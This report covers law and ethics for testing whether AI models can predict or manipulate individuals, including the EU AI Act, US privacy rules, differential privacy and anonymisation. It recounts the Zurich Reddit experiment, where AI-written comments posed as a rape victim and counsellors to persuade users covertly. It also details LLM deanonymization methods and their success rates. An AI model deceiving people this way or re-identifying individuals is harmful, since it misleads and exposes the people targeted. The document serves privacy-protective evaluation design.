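The EU's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that harmfully distort behaviour by exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans took effect in February 2025.

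These limits don't prevent a developer from finding out whether its model could manipulate people. The Act exempts systems built and used only for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a model's release, except for tests in real-world conditions. Forecasting choices from stored records at that stage fits the testing exemption. Even if a regulator decided that the 400-person test took place in real-world conditions, honest messages about a £3 bonus would fall far short of causing significant harm.

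However, the exemptions don't relax the GDPR. The AI Act allows developers to process sensitive data to detect bias, under strict conditions, but has no similar provision for testing manipulation. EU privacy law therefore limits the data developers can use to assess personalised manipulation, even though the EU's code of practice calls for that assessment.

The Act also bans using only a person's profile or personality traits to predict whether they will commit a crime. A researcher could still study how well an unreleased model predicts reoffending, but police could not use a model to single out suspects this way.

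Lawmakers amended the EU's AI Act in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that the changes simplify compliance and ban "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, but keep the law's main provisions. EU governments gave final approval in late June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

Since 2019, it has been a crime in France to reuse the identities of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a €300,000 fine. France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban, reasoning that such profiles could lead to pressure on judges or help people choose a favourable court.

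The French ban has no exception for research. A developer can't use a named judge's public rulings to test how well a model predicts that judge's decisions, even though judges are among the officials a manipulator would most like to influence. The developer could test predictions about French courts in general, but that wouldn't show how well the model predicts a particular person. Politicians are easier to study, because the GDPR lifts its ban on processing sensitive data for facts that people have clearly made public themselves, such as a senator's stated opinions.

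### The main American rules

American rules depend more on who runs the test and where the data come from.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it means for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Common Rule | Research that a federal agency conducts or supports | The researchers need informed consent and an ethics review, unless the study qualifies for an exemption |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Most companies | The developer must keep its promises to participants |
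| California Consumer Privacy Act | Larger companies that do business in California, and some that trade in data | Inferences count as personal information, and the contents of emails count as sensitive |
| Stored Communications Act | Email providers | A provider may hand over a message if either the sender or a recipient agrees |
| Video Privacy Protection Act | Companies that supply videos | They need a customer's written consent to disclose what that person watched |

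The Federal Trade Commission can make a company delete its models for breaking a promise about user data, as it did in 2021 with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had developed models with its users' photos. A developer that told participants it would use their emails only for a test, then used the emails to train a product, could lose the product.

The largest gap is in ethics review. An AI company that pays for its own test usually falls outside the Common Rule, so it may not need anyone's approval to predict the choices of 400 people. It should still ask for an independent review, preferably a binding one.

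### The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, such as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. For one group of comments, the researchers used a language model to guess each recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their Reddit history, and used these guesses to tailor the argument.

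The forum's users had not agreed to take part, and its rules ban undisclosed AI comments. The university's ethics committee had warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging. The committee recommended telling participants as much as possible and following the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers later switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. After the moderators made the experiment public, Reddit threatened legal action, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

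The researchers argued that they had to keep the study secret because a test people knew about would not be realistic. This is a serious argument when the subject is covert persuasion, since people read differently when they expect a bot. But in the team's draft results, tailored comments changed people's minds 18% of the time and untailored ones 17%, so profiling individuals without their knowledge, the most intrusive part of the study, made no clear difference.

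A forecasting test needs much less secrecy. The developer can tell participants that a model will try to predict their choices and show them what the model receives. Some might then try to prove the model wrong, as Scriven imagined, but the developer can keep the forecasts hidden until the end. In the decisions about real money, anyone who chooses badly to surprise the model will also end up with less money.

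### Friends and correspondents who never agreed

Ines can consent to sharing her own data, but not her sister's. If she emails her sister about the sister's depression, the email contains sensitive data about someone who may never hear of the test. Ines may keep the email because the GDPR exempts purely personal activities, but that exemption doesn't cover the developer, which would usually have to get the sister's explicit consent or rely on the rules for research. The developer would also have to tell the sister that it has her data, unless this would take disproportionate effort. American law largely lets Ines decide whether to share the email.

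In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) tried to filter out such information automatically. Their system reads a user's emails or screen and writes statements about the user, such as that they are probably going to a friend's wedding. Before storing anything, it uses a language model to predict whom the information is about and whether the user would want to share it, based partly on what the system has already learned about the user's habits.

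The researchers tested the system on 18 people's last 200 emails. Participants flagged 7 of 180 statements as violating their privacy, and one was surprised that the system had named their friends. In a second study, a participant objected that the filter had treated a sensitive subject as safe to store because the participant had discussed it with others.

A 4% failure rate might be acceptable to a user who can delete the statements. It would be worse for a test that processed 400 inboxes, because the people in the emails would not see the statements. The filter also relies on the user's sense of privacy, so it could miss something that would upset a friend but not the user.

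Using only the emails that participants wrote, as the 400-person test does, removes most of what other people said. The developer could also replace names and delete messages that are mainly about someone else. But these steps make the record less like the fraudster's, so the test may underestimate how much a stolen inbox would help him. To measure the difference, the developer could recruit a few small groups of friends or relatives who all agree to take part, then compare the model's accuracy with and without their messages to each other.

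### From Netflix ratings to anonymous interviews

Removing the participants' names will not make the records anonymous. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed this with the film ratings that Netflix had released for its contest. They imagined an attacker who knew a few films that someone had rated and roughly when. The attack compares this knowledge with every customer's record and gives more weight to films that few people have rated:

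weight of a film = 1 / ln(number of people who rated it)

A film with 50 ratings gets a weight of 0.26, and one with 100,000 gets 0.09, so a match on the obscure film counts about three times as much. The attack identifies a customer only if the best match is far ahead of the second best. Eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, were enough to single out 99% of customers in the data when the dates were accurate to within two weeks.

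Narayanan and Shmatikov then compared the Netflix data with public reviews by a few dozen users of the film site IMDb and found two very strong matches. A customer sued Netflix in 2009, partly under the Video Privacy Protection Act. Netflix settled in 2010 and cancelled a second contest.

That attack needed tables of ratings, but language models can work from ordinary text. Several teams have tried this on 1,250 interviews about using AI at work, which Anthropic published after removing some identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) took 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned a publication, and used a model with web search to identify the publication in 6 of them. Some scientists had revealed the crucial details only when the AI interviewer asked follow-up questions. Long interviews that help predict a person's choices therefore also make that person easier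 to identify.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, judged that they had identified 9 of 33 scientists from the same collection. They also tested their method on 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose names they knew because the users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked a model to work out who each person was. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for most of the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so an attacker could try all 400 participants in the prediction test for at most $1,600. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn profiles are probably easier to identify than most.

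In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) went through all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. At that rate, an attacker would identify about 14 of the 400 participants. The true figure could easily be higher, because a year of emails reveals far more about someone than one interview about work, and because a match can be correct even if nobody can verify it.

To measure the risk on cases where the right answer was known, Wen and Li then wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had discussed themselves publicly on Reddit. The best models identified 47–48% of these people. For the six strongest setups with web search, 89–97% of the names given with high confidence were right. An attacker could therefore act only on the high-confidence guesses.

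Even with names and other obvious identifiers hidden, at least one model identified the interviewee in 85.3% of a sample of interviews that models had previously been able to identify. Telling the models to respect privacy made them give fewer names, but in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the model had already found it. These people had unusually large public profiles, so the percentages would be lower for most participants. Still, open-weight models identified the interviewee in 15–28% of the interviews without searching the web. A tested model might likewise recognise a well-known participant, which would spoil both the forecast and the person's anonymity.

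Rewriting the text protects privacy better than hiding names. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) covers 53 of the Anthropic interviews that a model had linked to a person or to a small group, such as a paper's authors. After ordinary software had removed names, dates and similar details, models could still identify between 26 and 40 of the 53. The researchers then used a language model to find identifying clues and replace them with vaguer wording. This reduced the number to between 0 and 7, and kept 72–76% of the information useful for research.

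They did not test whether the missing quarter matters for prediction. It might not matter much, since Park and colleagues' model did almost as well with a bullet-point summary of an interview as with the transcript. But a rare detail, such as an unusual hobby, can both identify someone and help predict what they will buy.

### What existing projects released

Researchers who study individual-level prediction have made very different choices about their data.

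| Project | Source of the records | What others can get |
|---|---|---|
| *Twin-2K-500* | Paid survey participants | Individual answers, without the participants' recruitment identifiers |
| Park and colleagues | Paid interviews | No interview transcripts |
| BehaviorBench | Public trades by digital wallets | The full benchmark, for almost any use |
| myPersonality | Facebook users who donated data | Nothing from the owners since 2018, but copies survive |

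*Twin-2K-500* omits the recruitment identifiers, so outsiders cannot match participants to their accounts on the recruitment platform. The researchers could still invite the same people back for new studies. Answers to fixed questions are also harder to look up online than an interview. But they are not fully anonymous, because someone who knew that a person had taken part, and knew enough of that person's answers, might find the record and read the few hundred other answers in it.

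Yang and colleagues built BehaviorBench from trades that were already public, so they did not need to recruit anyone. They did not try to identify the wallets' owners, and they ask users not to do so or to target individuals, but their open licence permits almost any use. Traders also lose their anonymity if they post their wallet address online, because anyone can then connect them to every bet the wallet has made. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that others could use the same kind of modelling for manipulation or surveillance.

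The myPersonality data show how little control owners have over a dataset once they share it. Its owners stopped sharing it in 2018, but Di Cursi and colleagues could still use part of it in 2026, and Ye and colleagues trained Chiron on some of it. Someone who donated their Facebook data for psychology research in 2010 could hardly have expected it to be used to train a model that predicts behaviour. For a benchmark of private emails, Park and colleagues' choice is the safest of the four, although it makes their results harder for others to check.

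### What protection costs

A paid panel solves the problem of consent for the participants themselves. Shaikh and colleagues paid participants $75 each to let a system watch their screens for five days. At that rate, a panel of 400 would cost $30,000, and a year of emails would probably cost more. Selection bias is a harder problem, because people who hand over their emails to an AI company may be unusually open, and perhaps easier to predict than the fraudster's other victims. Shaikh and colleagues recruited their own acquaintances and acquaintances of those people, and one participant said they would never have installed the software without knowing and trusting the person behind it.

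An independent organisation, such as a government AI institute, can keep participants' records in a secure room, on computers with no internet connection. Developers bring their models there for testing, and only the scores leave. Outsiders can then check a result without seeing anyone's emails, and nobody can train the next model on those emails. But a developer has to trust the organisation with an unreleased model that thieves would value. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers instead, participants have to trust the developer with their emails.

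Participants would need to trust others least if the model ran on their own computers and sent back only a score. Shaikh and colleagues designed their system with this in mind, but in their studies the models ran on the researchers' own servers. The main language model has 70 billion parameters, which take up 35 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each, more than most laptops can hold in memory. No developer would install its best unreleased model on 400 laptops, so such a test would be limited to small open-weight models and could underestimate what larger ones can do.

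Caution also limits the size of a study. The ethics board allowed Shaikh and colleagues only five participants for the screen study, in case the system made harmful mistakes. If each participant made 50 decisions, and correct predictions were as closely correlated within each person as in the earlier example, the interval around an accuracy of 70% would be about ±11 points, far too wide to detect a gain of a few points.

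Artificial people avoid most of these problems. In Wen and Li's study, 30 evaluators could not tell artificial interviews from real ones. The study's interviews suit a test of re-identification because each has a correct answer, the name of the real person behind it. But an artificial person makes no real choices. If a language model invented both the emails and the decisions, the test would measure how well one model predicts another. Artificial records are still useful for checking the software before any real emails arrive.

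### Adding noise to the score

Even a published average reveals a little about the people in it. Someone who knew the scores of the other 399 participants could work out Ines's from the average. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise before publication. Any one person's data can then change the probability of each possible result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε = 1. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

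A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The spread of the noise depends on how far one person can move the result:

noise scale = largest effect of one person / ε

Each participant's score is the share of their 50 decisions that the model predicted correctly, so it lies between 0 and 1. Replacing one of the 400 people can change the average by at most 1/400, or 0.0025. With ε = 1, the noise scale is therefore also 0.0025, a quarter of a percentage point. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.0025, or about 0.35 points. The test already had a standard error of 0.6 points, so the total becomes:

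√(0.6² + 0.35²) ≈ 0.7 points

The 95% confidence interval widens from ±1.2 points to about ±1.4, which is a low price for the protection.

Each result needs more noise as the number of published results grows. If the developer publishes 20 averages and wants ε = 1 for all of them together, the simplest approach gives each one an ε of 0.05. The noise scale is then 0.0025 / 0.05 = 0.05, or 5 points, which would hide most of the effects the test is meant to measure. Results for small groups also need more noise. An average over the most predictable tenth covers only 40 people, so it needs a noise scale of 2.5 points even if it is the only result published. The developer should therefore decide in advance which few results matter most, such as the accuracy and the gain from personal data.

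This noise protects only the published scores, not the emails, which the model reads in full. Some methods apply differential privacy to text by randomly replacing words, but Li, Wen and Li point out that strong versions often damage the text's meaning. The method they tested used an ε of at least 10 for each word or part of a word. At an ε of 10, the limit is a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, for a single word, and an email contains many. The emails' safety therefore depends on who controls the computers that hold them and how soon someone deletes the files.
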